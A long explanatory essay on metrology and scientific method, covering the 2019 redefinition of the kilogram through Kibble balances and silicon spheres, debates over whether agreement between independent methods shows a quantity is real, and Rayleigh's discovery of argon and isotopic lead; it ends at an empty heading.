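The Planck constant, h, has the unit kg m² s⁻¹. Since the metre and the second already rested on constants of nature, giving h a fixed value would also fix the kilogram. Until 2019, laboratories started from a known mass and measured h. Now h is exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, and the same experiments measure mass. If the chosen value had been too high by 1 part in 10 million, every mass measured with the new definition would have come out 100 µg per kilogram too high.

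### Weighing with electricity

In a *Kibble balance*, named after the British physicist Bryan Kibble, an electromagnetic force holds up a weight. Physicists use it in two modes. In *weighing mode*, they send a current I through a coil in a magnetic field until the force on the coil balances the weight of the mass m:

mg = BLI

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, B is the strength of the field and L is the length of wire in the coil. Nobody can measure B and L to a few parts in 100 million. In *moving mode*, the physicists therefore move the same coil through the same field at a speed v and measure the voltage U that this generates:

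U = BLv

Dividing one equation by the other removes BL and leaves

m = UI/(gv)

BIPM's balance moves its coil at 1 millimetre per second, so for a 1 kg mass both UI and mgv are about a hundredth of a watt.

The Planck constant, h, enters through the electrical measurements. Physicists measure U by comparing it with the voltage of a superconducting device, which is a known multiple of h/e, where e is the electron's charge. They find I by passing it through a resistor and measuring the voltage across the resistor, again as a multiple of h/e. They calibrate the resistor against a quantum effect that gives a resistance of h/e² divided by a whole number. The product UI is therefore proportional to (h/e) × (h/e) ÷ (h/e²), which is h.

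The physicists still have to measure g where the mass hangs, because gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million for each metre of height. A height error of 1 centimetre shifts the result by about 3 µg. The coil also has to move almost exactly vertically. In Türkiye's balance, alignment alone contributes about 22 µg of uncertainty, even after recent improvements.

### Counting the atoms in a sphere

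The other route, the *X-ray crystal density method*, starts with a nearly perfect sphere of silicon, about 94 millimetres across. Silicon atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern of cubes with eight atoms each. If the sphere has a volume V and each cube has sides of length a, the mass is

m = (8V/a³) × m_Si + m_surface

where m_Si is the average mass of a silicon atom and m_surface is the mass of the thin layer of oxide and dirt on the sphere. There are about 2.15 × 10²⁵ atoms. Experimenters also make a small correction for missing atoms and impurities.

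Lasers measure the sphere's diameter, and X-rays measure a. To find the volume to 2 parts in 100 million, the experimenters need the diameter to about 0.6 nanometres, roughly the width of one of the crystal's cubes. The average atomic mass (chemists use the *molar mass*, the mass of a fixed number of atoms) depends on the mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. The spheres are therefore made almost entirely of silicon-28. The surface layer weighs around 90 µg, several times the uncertainty the laboratories aim for, so they have to measure it as well.

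To get m_Si from h, physicists use the very precisely measured ratio of h to the mass of an atom. This ratio comes partly from experiments like the one on rubidium whose 2011 value was wrong by about 3 parts in a billion. An error of that size changes the mass of a 1 kg sphere by only 3 µg.

The two methods are vulnerable to different errors. A wrong value of g or a tilted coil would affect only the Kibble balance, and a wrong isotope mixture or a misjudged oxide layer would affect only the sphere. But before 2019 the methods were not completely independent, because both measured h with masses calibrated, through several intermediate weights, against the prototype. An error in that chain would have shifted both results equally. In 2014, BIPM weighed its working standards against the prototype and had to adjust the mass unit it supplied to laboratories.

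### Conditions set in advance

In 2005, the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), which advises the international body that oversees units of measurement, considered a proposal to redefine the kilogram as early as 2007. In its *Conditions for a new definition of the kilogram* (2005), the committee noted that experiments still disagreed by up to 1 part in a million, or 1,000 µg per kilogram. The best weights in industry were uncertain by only 80 µg, so the committee asked for the discrepancy to be resolved first.

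The committee made its conditions more specific in *Considerations on a new definition of the kilogram* (2010) and revised them in *On a new definition of the kilogram* (2013). The 2013 version had four:

- At least three independent experiments, including work with both methods, had to give consistent values of h with uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 100 million (50 µg per kilogram).
- At least one of them had to reach 2 parts in 100 million (20 µg).
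- The laboratories had to compare the masses they used as directly as possible with the prototype.
- They had to test the procedures for producing and distributing the new kilogram.

The wording on consistency changed more than the limits on uncertainty:

| Year | What the committee wrote about agreement |
|---|---|
| 2005 | No significant unresolved discrepancies between independent experiments |
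| 2010 | Values consistent at the 95 percent level of confidence |
| 2013 | "Consistent values", with no level of confidence |
| 2017 | Condition declared met, without the word "consistent" |

### How the large gap closed

Researchers suspected that the silicon was causing the milligram gap. The early spheres contained natural silicon, a mixture of three isotopes, and a small error in measuring their proportions gives a wrong average atomic mass. The International Avogadro Coordination switched to enriched silicon-28, in which such an error matters far less.

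Some Kibble balances were wrong too. NIST discounted the value from its third balance after building a fourth. When a delegate asked in 2017 what had been wrong with the old one, Carl Williams of NIST could only speculate that the fault was in the electronics, according to CCM's *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017). The Swiss laboratory METAS did trace its systematic error, which came from software. As with the proton radius, physicists mostly replaced the bad values without finding out exactly what had caused them.

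### The vote in 2017

By May 2017, when the CCM met to decide whether to redefine the kilogram, seven results had uncertainties below 50 µg per kilogram. The lowest, 9 µg per kilogram, came from Canada's National Research Council (NRC). If uncertainty had been the only criterion, the data would easily have passed.

Lars Nielsen of Denmark's metrology institute showed that the results were not consistent. The full set failed the chi-squared test at the 2.2 percent level, meaning that chance would produce that much scatter about once in 45 times. The three clearly independent experiments, from NRC, NIST and the Avogadro team, failed at 0.15 percent. To make these three compatible, he had to multiply their uncertainties by 2.55. This raised NRC's uncertainty to 23 µg, and no result then met the second condition.

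The committee could have restored consistency by dropping the newest silicon result, but the German and Japanese laboratories trusted it more than the earlier silicon results. Results also disagreed within each method. Enrico Massa, from Italy's metrology institute, pointed out that two Kibble balances disagreed with each other and that the silicon method gave different values for different crystals. Errors in individual experiments therefore seemed the likely cause, as with Newton's constant.

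The laboratories had done better in a 2016 trial comparison, in which five of them determined the masses of 1 kg standards and four agreed with the average to within one standard uncertainty. Nielsen thought the agreement was so good because the participants in effect already knew what the results would be. Alan Steele of NRC disagreed and described how rigorously his laboratory had worked. A blind comparison would have avoided this disagreement.

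Frank Härtig of PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, said the laboratories had not met the conditions. He noted that CODATA's recommended values of h since 1998 had moved by the equivalent of 200 µg per kilogram, and proposed waiting four years. Antonio Possolo, the NIST statistician, saw no significant drift after accounting for the uncertainties. Nielsen concluded that the laboratories had met the conditions "in spirit", and the committee recommended going ahead.

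In *For a new definition of the kilogram in 2018* (2017), the CCM acknowledged that the most recent results failed the chi-squared test, but it expected CODATA's value to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. It also asked laboratories not to rely on their own experiments alone when calibrating weights for others.

### An average kilogram

Without that request, the mass assigned to a weight could have depended on which country calibrated it. Stock, Davidson and Fang (2022), in *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition*, put the possible difference at up to 70 µg. The total uncertainty allowed when calibrating the most accurate class of commercial 1 kg weights is about 83 µg, so a 70 µg difference would have taken up most of it.

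Laboratories therefore use a *consensus value*, which BIPM derives from key comparisons. Each participant determines the mass of one or two 1 kg standards with its own Kibble balance or silicon sphere, then sends them to BIPM. Staff there weigh all the standards against each other and against BIPM's platinum-iridium ones. Joint tests of AI systems partly resemble this format. Each comparison gives a *reference value*, the weighted mean of the participants' results, and the consensus value is the unweighted mean of the last three reference values. In the first two calculations, the 2014 weighing of the prototype and the 2016 trial took the place of missing comparisons.

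BIPM expresses the result as the mass that the old prototype would now have:

| From | Mass of the old prototype | Values averaged (µg above or below 1 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | 1 kg | None |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 µg | 0, +12, −19 |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 µg | +12, −19, −15 |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 µg | −19, −15, −11 |

The last three reference values average −14.9 µg, but the official value is −12 µg because the committee limits each change to 5 µg. *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains that this limit keeps the world's weights from jumping whenever an experiment improves or a laboratory joins. The official value has moved further from zero with each update, even though the reference values have moved closer to zero, because older results drop out of the average.

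The committee chose the consensus value's standard uncertainty of 20 µg instead of calculating it. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) gives 4.7 µg as the calculated uncertainty of the mean. The larger figure is typical of a mature experiment and, according to CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement. Like dark uncertainty, it allows for errors that nobody has identified, but it also sets a target for the laboratories.

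In 2017 BIPM could calibrate a national laboratory's platinum-iridium kilogram with an uncertainty of about 4.5 µg relative to the prototype. By 2022 the uncertainty had risen to 21 µg, nearly all of it from the consensus value. The kilogram no longer depends on a cylinder that might drift, but laboratories can't yet reproduce the new kilogram as precisely as they could copy the old one.

### The third comparison

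Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, six with Kibble balances, one with the closely related joule balance and three with silicon spheres. In *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026) report that BIPM made 468 separate comparisons of the standards. These gave the standards' relative masses with an uncertainty of a few micrograms at most, so nearly all the disagreement came from the laboratories' own experiments. One of China's two standards differed from the other by 195 µg, and the Chinese laboratory agreed to withdraw it after nobody could find a clear reason.

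The four most precise experiments have taken part in all three comparisons. Their results, in micrograms relative to BIPM's own standards, were:

| Laboratory | Method | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (Canada) | Kibble balance | −3.4 ± 11.8 | +3.8 ± 11.2 | +9.5 ± 11.8 |
| NIST (US) | Kibble balance | −18.5 ± 27.0 | −15.8 ± 26.6 | −15.0 ± 13.5 |
| NMIJ (Japan) | Silicon sphere | −16.6 ± 21.4 | −8.6 ± 23.4 | −21.5 ± 21.0 |
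| PTB (Germany) | Silicon sphere | −39.9 ± 12.8 | −46.3 ± 14.2 | −18.5 ± 13.7 |

In 2021, the results from NRC and PTB, the two most precise laboratories in 2019 and 2021, differed by 50 µg, or 2.8 sigma. In 2024 they differed by 28 µg, or 1.5 sigma. PTB had found an error in its analysis. It measures the oxide on its spheres with X-rays, and the analysis software had overestimated the background in the spectra and so underestimated the oxygen. Correcting this added about 15 µg to the mass of each sphere, and PTB concluded that a similar error had affected its 2019 and 2021 results.

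The correction explains only about half of the 28 µg shift in PTB's result. PTB's two reference spheres still differ by about 10 µg, and PTB can't explain why its two travelling standards have disagreed in all three comparisons.

The ten results passed the consistency test comfortably, with a chi-squared of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9. But the test can miss a disagreement between the most precise experiments, because most of the others have large uncertainties and add little to the total. NRC alone accounts for more than half of the 5.5. Its result lies 20.2 µg from the reference value, slightly more than twice its uncertainty (2u = 19.8 µg). In 2019 the data also passed the test, although the two most precise results disagreed.

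The committee has set conditions for ending the arrangement and letting laboratories rely on their own experiments:

- At least five experiments have uncertainties of no more than 40 µg, agree with the reference value and give consistent results in two comparisons in a row.
- At least three of these reach 20 µg.
- The consistent experiments include both methods.
- The consensus value is within 5 µg of the latest reference value.

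The last two conditions are now met, since the consensus value is −12 µg and the latest reference value is −10.7 µg. The second is narrowly unmet. NIST, NRC and PTB have uncertainties below 20 µg, but NRC's result is slightly too far from the reference value, and Japan's uncertainty is 21 µg. PTB's result agreed with the reference value in 2024 but not in 2021. The committee will therefore probably need at least one more comparison, and it now holds them every three years.

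### Did the committee relax its own conditions?

The committee relaxed its requirement for consistency but kept its uncertainty limits unchanged from 2010 to 2017. Those limits mean little unless the results agree. An uncertainty of 9 µg is a claim about how close a result is to the truth, and if three such claims contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. When Nielsen enlarged the uncertainties enough to make the three results agree, no experiment met the 20 µg limit. PTB was right that the 2017 data did not meet the conditions the committee had written in 2013.

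The decision was still reasonable, because choosing a value for h in a definition is different from claiming to know it. If the chosen number was slightly off, the new kilogram differs slightly from the old one, but no physical theory is wrong as a result. CODATA put the uncertainty at about 10 µg, too small to matter to almost anyone who uses weights. The laboratories still disagreed, but now about masses, and they could manage that by using a consensus value. Physicists trying to find the radius of the proton could not have settled it by agreeing on a number.

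Waiting four years, as Härtig proposed, probably wouldn't have resolved the disagreement. NRC's and PTB's results were further apart in the 2021 comparison than in 2019, and PTB didn't publish its explanation of the oxide error until 2025.

The conditions were most useful in 2005, when they stopped a redefinition that might have changed the kilogram by hundreds of micrograms. They also gave laboratories a target and objectors specific criteria to cite. In 2017 the CCM had to record in its own recommendation that the results were inconsistent, and then find a way to deal with that. The proton radius dispute had no such conditions, and one physicist declared it resolved too early.

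## Does agreement between independent methods show that a quantity is real?

The committee that redefined the kilogram required evidence from both Kibble balances and silicon spheres, because two such different methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Some scientists and philosophers go further and argue that if several unrelated methods give the same value for a quantity, the quantity must exist. This is called the *robustness* argument. A result is robust if it stays about the same when the method, the data or the assumptions change.

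### Perrin counts molecules

The classic example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument for molecules in the early twentieth century. Chemists already knew the relative weights of atoms, but in his 1926 Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, Perrin pointed out that their formulas would be the same if every atom were a thousand times lighter. To show that molecules were more than a convenient way of writing formulas, physicists needed the actual mass of a molecule, so they looked for Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen or the equivalent amount of any other substance. Early estimates from the viscosity of gases ran from 40 to 120 × 10²².

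Perrin's best-known method relied on how gases thin with height. The heavier the molecules, the faster the gas thins. Oxygen at 0 °C would thin to half its density about every 5 km. Perrin reasoned that tiny grains suspended in water should behave like very heavy molecules, and he counted them at different heights. If their number halves every 5 micrometres, a billionth of 5 km, each grain weighs a billion times as much as an oxygen molecule, after a correction for buoyancy. Perrin worked out the mass of a grain, and from that he calculated the mass of a molecule and therefore N.

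Another method used radium. One gram emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles per second, so 226.5 grams, which contain N atoms, emit 7.7 × 10¹². Physicists also knew that a fraction 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ of the atoms decays every second. Dividing 7.7 × 10¹² by that fraction gives N.

In his book *Atoms*, first published in French in 1913, Perrin listed 13 values, including these:

| Phenomenon | N (10²²) |
|---|---|
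| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Grains at different heights in water | 68.3 |
| Diffusion of grains | 69 |
| Blue of the sky (Perrin added a question mark) | 60 |
| Light from a hot furnace | 64 |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Alpha particles from radium | 71 |

The highest of the 13 was 75. Perrin thought that this agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty".

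### The argument and its limits

The argument has three premises:

1. Several methods give about the same value for a quantity.
2. The methods have unrelated sources of error.
3. If the quantity did not exist, or had a very different value, such methods would be very unlikely to agree.

The conclusion is that the quantity probably exists and has about that value.

If molecules did not exist and each of Perrin's 13 methods produced a random number between 40 and 120, the chance that all 13 would fall within 15 of each other, as his did, would be about one in 50 million.

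Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, describes this as a no-miracles argument, because it would be a miracle if independent experiments agreed on something that wasn't there. He mentions the objection that such arguments ignore the base rate, meaning how plausible the claim was beforehand. In terms of odds,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(agreement if the quantity is real) / P(agreement if it is not)

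The probability that the methods would agree without being right includes every way this could happen, not just coincidence. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a shared error would make them agree, their agreement can multiply the odds that the quantity is real by at most 100, however unlikely a coincidence is. Another method would help only if it did not share that error.

### How independent are independent methods?

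Methods are rarely completely independent. Most of the older proton radius values from hydrogen, for example, used the same 1S–2S frequency. Stegenga notes that scientists often calibrate new techniques against old ones, and that it is hard to say exactly what independence requires.

Perrin's values had errors in common too. Since 2019, N has been exactly 60.2214076 × 10²² by definition, and 11 of his 13 values were higher. The 13 values average 66.0 × 10²². Their scatter suggests an uncertainty of about 1.2 × 10²², but the average was too high by more than four times that amount. *Trouble with Hubble* (Smeenk 2022) cites a historical study by George Smith and Raghav Seth, which found that Perrin had substantially underestimated the systematic errors common to his preferred measurements. New techniques, including Robert Millikan's, then lowered the value.

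But these errors moved N by only about 10 percent. They seem unlikely to have produced similar numbers from experiments on radium, furnaces and grains in water if molecules did not exist. The argument therefore supports the existence of molecules more strongly than it supports Perrin's value for N.

Agreement between methods can also lead people to believe in something that doesn't exist. Microbiologists prepared bacteria for the electron microscope in several ways and saw *mesosomes*, apparent folds in the cell membrane that biologists now think the preparation created. Stegenga uses this case to argue against robustness, though he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about what it shows.

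He also suggests that several mediocre experiments may be no better than one, just as several invalid arguments are no better than one. This comparison is misleading because weak evidence can add up. If two witnesses who haven't spoken to each other each read number plates correctly only one time in ten, and both report the same plate, they are almost certainly right.

Scientists can also create agreement by correcting their experiments only until the results match, which is why some of them work blind. They can also leave out results that don't fit. *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant* (Gueguen, 2022) discusses a 2019 conference at which three new methods gave 73.3, 73.3 and 73.9 for the Hubble constant. Many cosmologists took this as strong support for the distance ladder's high value. A fourth method, using red giants, gave 69.8, and Gueguen points out that the agreement held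 only if they excluded it.

### What if the methods disagree?

Stegenga's main objection is that different methods usually disagree, and the robustness argument gives no guidance when they do. His example is influenza. Clinicians rarely saw outbreaks spread over long distances and believed that people caught it through close contact. Other scientists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, animal studies and a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger infected many others. A 2007 UK guideline on protecting hospital staff appealed to the "balance of evidence" but didn't explain how the evidence had been weighed.

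Measurements of a physical quantity are easier to compare than models and clinical experience because they share units and have stated uncertainties. But Bailey's survey showed that disagreement is common in physics too, and the statistical methods for combining discordant results don't identify which result is faulty.

Stegenga is therefore right that the argument has little bearing on discordant results. But he goes too far when he calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases on the grounds that having several methods created the problem. If physicists had never measured muonic hydrogen, the accepted proton radius would still have been wrong, and they would have had less reason to suspect it.

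### Can both sides of the Hubble dispute be robust?

The Hubble dispute is a hard case for the argument because both sides say their results are robust. Forgione (2025), in *The Disunity of Robustness*, argues that this happens because they have no agreed definition of robustness. Astronomers who use the distance ladder appeal to *measurement robustness*, since different instruments and methods give a Hubble constant of about 73 km/s/Mpc. Cosmologists who use the microwave background appeal to *derivational robustness*, since their result stays near 67 when they vary the parameters of the standard model. Forgione argues that people can defend either explanation, hidden errors or new physics, by choosing the definition that suits them.

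He is right that the word causes confusion, but the two claims don't contradict each other. The first is that the measured Hubble constant of 73 doesn't depend on a particular instrument or type of star, and the second is that the standard model implies about 67. Both could be true if the model were wrong, or if an error affected the whole distance ladder. They conflict only if someone treats a result's stability within the model as evidence that the model is true.

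Forgione proposes testing robustness in stages. Astronomers would first vary the suspected sources of error for one type of star, then compare types of star, then compare the distance ladder with methods that don't need it, and only then compare measurements of the late and early universe. The stage at which a result fails would show roughly where the disagreement arises.

### One good indicator or many?

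Gueguen traces part of the dispute to a 1970s disagreement about method. Sandage wanted to concentrate on perfecting the best distance indicators, whereas de Vaucouleurs preferred to "spread the risks" by averaging many. Using many indicators protects against an error in one of them, but it can mean relying on methods that nobody yet understands well.

Her main example is the gravitational lensing value of 73.3 from the 2019 conference. The lensing method shared almost nothing with the distance ladder, so their agreement seemed especially convincing until researchers relaxed the assumption about the mass of the lensing galaxies and the value fell. Gueguen argues that astronomers would have stopped looking for this problem if they had accepted the agreement as proof.

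Gueguen therefore puts *systematic replication* first, which means changing one part of a measurement and keeping the rest the same. Cepheids and red giants suit this because astronomers can use either with the same anchors and supernovae. In one comparison, the two kinds of star gave consistent distances for 28 nearby galaxies but not for the 10 supernova galaxies measured with both. She concluded that undiscovered errors remained and that it was too early to speak of a crisis in cosmology.

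Later work supports her method more than her conclusion. The H0 Distance Network found that Cepheids made little difference when it kept the supernovae the same, and its two separate routes agreed. The distance ladder has therefore passed a good part of the test she set, although a 2 or 3 percent error could remain.

### Direct and conceptual replication

Matarese and McCoy (2024), in *When "Replicability" Is More than Just "Reliability"*, classify replications by the kind of error they test for. A *direct replication* repeats an experiment with substantially the same sources of systematic error, so it tests precision (the amount of random error). A *conceptual replication* measures the same quantity using a method with different systematic errors, so it tests accuracy.

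How independent a conceptual replication should be from the original depends on whether the results agree. Agreement between the microwave background and the Cepheids would have been stronger evidence than agreement between Cepheids and red giants, because the first two methods have less in common. When results disagree, similar methods make the cause easier to find. The gap between the microwave background and the Cepheids could have many causes, but if two distance ladders differ only in their stars, those stars are the obvious place to look. Matarese and McCoy therefore reject a general rule that one kind of replication should come first, whereas Gueguen puts systematic replication before robustness.

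It seems better to try other methods before perfecting the existing ones, partly because the existing ones may share an error. If astronomers had perfected the Cepheid and red giant methods before trying anything else, they could still have missed an error in the supernovae that both use.

Matarese and McCoy acknowledge that the distinction between direct and conceptual replication is less clear in practice. NIST's repeat of BIPM's measurement of Newton's constant looks like a direct replication, but it also exposed systematic effects.

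Pooling all the results can hide disagreement between methods. A histogram of Hubble constant measurements from the past four decades has a single, fairly normal-looking peak, and the disagreement becomes visible only when the results are grouped by method. The choice of groups also matters. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos separate distance ladder measurements from all others, rather than late-universe measurements from early-universe ones.

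### Why a discrepancy needs a model

Smeenk argues that cosmologists learn more from a discrepancy if they take their model seriously, meaning that they treat every mismatch between the model and the data as having a physical cause that they should look for. Without a model linking the early universe to the late one, 67 and 73 would not be conflicting values of the same quantity.

His example of successful agreement is the density of ordinary matter. Cosmologists can calculate it from the deuterium made in the first few minutes after the big bang, which gives 0.021 ± 0.002 in their units, or from the cosmic microwave background, released much later, which gives 0.022 ± 0.001. Both calculations use fairly well-understood physics and depend little on dark matter or dark energy. But cosmologists need the standard cosmological model to connect the two periods and show that the results describe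 the same quantity.

This argument may be circular, because cosmologists use the model to establish the agreement and then cite the agreement as evidence for the model. Smeenk's answer is to first check whether each measurement separately gives a stable value that becomes more precise with better data. Cosmologists can then test how much the comparison depends on particular parts of the model. Similarly, in Chang's account of thermometers, scientists use an imperfect standard to learn how to correct it.

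Scientists can take a model seriously without believing that it is literally true. Chemists model a two-atom molecule as a rigid dumb-bell, although real molecules vibrate, and they discovered that oxygen has several isotopes by investigating small departures from such models. Smeenk is less impressed by many of the theories that cosmologists have proposed to remove the Hubble discrepancy, because these theories change the link between the early and late universe and so make it harder to check one measurement against the other. That difficulty is a good reason to look for errors first, but it doesn't make the standard model more likely to be true.

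### What does agreement establish?

Even when all the methods agree, philosophers can still dispute what is real. Perrin noted that eliminating N from his 13 equations leaves 12 that contain only observable quantities. One of them would predict how fast tiny spheres diffuse in water from the brightness of the yellow light leaving a furnace. According to Smeenk, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen accepts that Perrin showed molecular theory to be well connected to measurement, but denies that this proves molecules exist. Realists reply that without molecules, it would be very strange if a furnace's light could be used to predict anything about spheres in water. Perrin thought it would be a mistake to discard the theory that had led physicists to these equations.

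Agreement between methods supports a quantity's existence more strongly than disagreement counts against it. When results disagree, either no single quantity fits the definition, or at least one result is wrong or has too small an uncertainty. Matarese and McCoy say that if all the Hubble teams had correctly included every source of uncertainty, the only reasonable conclusion would be that the Hubble constant has no unique value. But no team can be certain that it has done so.

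Stegenga likewise accepts that a claim can be true even if the evidence for it isn't robust. In the 1970s, astronomers disagreed by a factor of two about the Hubble constant, but this was not a good reason to doubt that the universe was expanding. The highest and lowest values of Newton's constant measured since 2000 differ by less than 0.1 percent, whereas the values that convinced Perrin that molecules exist differed by up to 25 percent.

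## How can one tell a faulty method from two different quantities?

Physicists usually blame an error when two results disagree, and they are usually right. In two cases from the history of chemistry, though, both results were correct because the chemists had unknowingly measured different things. Proving this took a lot of work.

### Two kinds of nitrogen

In the early 1890s the British physicist Lord Rayleigh was measuring the densities of gases. To get nitrogen, he removed the oxygen from air by bubbling the air through ammonia and heating the mixture, so that the oxygen combined with the ammonia's hydrogen. His results agreed with each other, and he thought he had finished. He then tried the more usual method, in which red-hot copper absorbs the oxygen, expecting the same answer. This nitrogen was about one part in a thousand heavier. In *Argon*, a public lecture of 1895, Rayleigh admitted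 that he at first regarded the difference "only with disgust and impatience".

Rayleigh described the problem in *Density of Nitrogen*, an 1892 letter to the journal *Nature*, and asked chemists for suggestions. He had changed only one component between the two methods, replacing the first tube of hot copper with a bottle of ammonia. He had already tested for the obvious errors. Leftover oxygen could have made the heavier gas too heavy only if it made up about 1 percent of the gas, and a sensitive chemical test found none. Leftover hydrogen could have made the lighter gas too light if the purifying stages had failed to remove it, so he added hydrogen to the heavier gas before those stages. The density of that gas did not change.

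His next step was to make the gap bigger. "One's instinct at first is to try to get rid of a discrepancy", he said, but he thought this was a mistake. Only about a seventh of the nitrogen in the ammonia method came from the ammonia, and the rest came from the air. He replaced the air with pure oxygen, so that all the nitrogen came from ammonia, and the gap grew about fivefold, to half a percent. He then prepared nitrogen in several other ways and weighed each sample in the same glass globe:

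| Origin | How he obtained the nitrogen | Weight (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Oxygen removed with hot copper | 2.3103 |
| Air | Oxygen removed with hot iron | 2.3100 |
| Air | Oxygen removed with an iron compound, without heat | 2.3102 |
| Chemicals | From nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| Chemicals | From nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| Chemicals | From ammonium nitrite, purified at red heat | 2.2987 |
| Chemicals | From ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |
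| Chemicals | From urea | 2.2985 |

The two averages differ by 11 milligrams, while the results for air differ from each other by at most 0.3 milligrams and those for chemically produced nitrogen by at most 1.6. Leftover oxygen was now an even less likely explanation. Rayleigh (1894), in *On an Anomaly Encountered in Determinations of the Density of Nitrogen Gas*, calculated that about a sixth of the air's oxygen would have had to pass over the hot copper without reacting to produce the difference.

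Rayleigh at first suspected that some of the molecules in chemical nitrogen had split into single atoms, which would make the gas lighter. Chemists told him that such atoms would soon recombine, so he stored some of the light gas for eight months and weighed it again. Its weight had not changed. The remaining possibility was that nitrogen from air contained something heavier.

Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay then removed the nitrogen to see what was left. Rayleigh combined it with oxygen in an electric arc, and Ramsay absorbed it in red-hot magnesium. Each was left with a gas that made up about 1 percent of the original volume and reacted with nothing they tried. They named it argon. Henry Cavendish had probably seen it in 1785, when he did a similar experiment with electric sparks and could not get rid of a last small bubble.

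Rayleigh and Ramsay (1895), in *Argon, a New Constituent of the Atmosphere*, gave three kinds of evidence that argon caused the gap:

- They recovered the nitrogen that the magnesium had absorbed from air, by converting it to ammonia and back. It weighed 2.2992 grams, almost exactly the same as chemical nitrogen.
- They put 15 litres of chemical nitrogen through the same procedure and got only a fortieth of the argon that nitrogen from air would have given. They attributed this small amount to argon dissolved in the water they used and to an air leak.
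- They predicted argon's density from the gap. If argon makes up a fraction a of the gas from air, and D, D′ and d are the weights of chemical nitrogen, nitrogen from air and argon in the same globe, then ad + (1 − a)D = D′. With a = 0.0104, this gives 3.38 grams for d, which makes argon 20.6 times as dense as hydrogen. Weighing argon gave 19.7.

The prediction was a little high because some argon had dissolved in water, so their value of a was too low. The modern proportion, about 1.2 percent, gives 19.8.

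Whether the copper method was faulty depends on what Rayleigh wanted to measure. It gave the correct density for air without its oxygen, water vapour and carbon dioxide, but the wrong density for nitrogen. Averaging the two kinds of result would have given 2.3046 grams, the weight of neither gas.

### Several kinds of lead

The second case concerns atomic weight, the average mass of an element's atoms on a scale that then set oxygen at 16. By 1913, physicists believed that radium turned into a form of lead by losing five helium atoms, each of weight 3.99. Radium's atomic weight was 225.97, so this lead's should be 206.02, but ordinary lead's was about 207.15. Kasimir Fajans and Frederick Soddy independently proposed that atoms of different weights could be chemically the same element. Soddy called them *isotopes*. On this theory, lead from uranium ores, where radium forms, should be lighter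 than ordinary lead, and lead from thorium ores should be heavier, at about 208.

Theodore Richards of Harvard, an expert on atomic weights, tested this with Max Lembert, a student of Fajans. For *The Atomic Weight of Lead of Radioactive Origin* (1914), they purified lead from several ores and analysed every sample by the same method. They turned the lead into lead chloride and measured how much silver it took to remove the chlorine.

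| Source of the lead | Atomic weight |
|---|---|
| Uraninite, North Carolina | 206.40 |
| Pitchblende, Bohemia | 206.57 |
| Carnotite, Colorado | 206.59 |
| Thorianite, Ceylon | 206.82 |
| Pitchblende, England | 206.86 |
| Ordinary lead | 207.15 |

The largest difference from ordinary lead is 0.75, or 0.36 percent. Further purification did not change any sample's atomic weight, and the one radioactive sample they tested had the same ultraviolet spectrum as ordinary lead. Richards had also been looking for such differences in other elements since 1887, and found none between copper from Germany and Lake Superior or between calcium from Vermont and Italy. His technique therefore probably did not produce spurious differences between samples from different places.

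Lead from thorianite is lighter than ordinary lead, but this need not contradict the theory, because thorianite contains uranium as well as thorium, so its lead is a mixture. Soddy and Hyman tested lead from thorite, which contains much less uranium. Atomistry's *Atomic Weight, History* gives their average as 208.4, which is higher than the modern value of 208.0 for pure thorium lead but differs from ordinary lead in the predicted direction. Scientific American's *The Complexity of the Chemical Elements* reports that Richards and Wadsworth got 206.085 from a carefully chosen Norwegian uranium mineral, very close to the predicted 206.02.

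In 1927 Francis Aston examined ordinary lead with an instrument that separates atoms by mass. According to FRIB Nuclear Data Group's *206Pb*, he found atoms of mass 206, 207 and 208 in the ratio 4 : 3 : 7, which gives an average mass of 207.2. According to CIAAW's *Lead*, the international commission responsible for standard atomic weights has since 2020 given lead a range, from 206.14 to 207.94, rather than a single value. Anyone who needs a more precise value has to specify where the lead came from, just as the machine shop had to specify the rod's temperature.

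### How these gaps differed from ordinary errors

Four features distinguished these gaps from most errors, though some are better evidence than others.

They were stable, but that alone is weak evidence of two different quantities, because a systematic error can be just as stable, as may have happened in BIPM's two measurements of Newton's constant.

The discrepancies also persisted when the experimenters changed the procedure. Rayleigh's work with urea shows that an ordinary error can go away after such a change. The first gas he made from urea smelled like a dead rat, corroded the mercury in his pump and weighed more than nitrogen from air. When he passed it over hot metals, the extra weight disappeared. The 11-milligram gap between nitrogen from air and nitrogen from chemical compounds remained whether he used hot copper, hot iron or no heat at all.

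The results depended on the origin of the sample, which is better evidence of two different quantities, but an impurity can also depend on the origin. Hydrogen left over from the ammonia, for example, would have made only the chemical nitrogen too light. Rayleigh could rule this out because nitrogen from four other chemical preparations was just as light, and because he had shown that his apparatus removed hydrogen.

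Finally, separating out a component removed the difference. This is the strongest evidence, because Rayleigh and Ramsay could collect the component and study it. They also showed without chemistry that nitrogen from air was a mixture. They drew air through porous clay tobacco pipes with a vacuum outside, so that lighter molecules leaked out faster, and collected the 2 percent that remained. The nitrogen from this air was about 3.5 milligrams heavier than usual. Soddy reported that diffusion also partly separated the isotopes of neon, changing the gas's density but not its spectrum. Chemical purification could not separate the isotopes of lead, so Richards and Lembert had to infer that they were there.

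### Six tests

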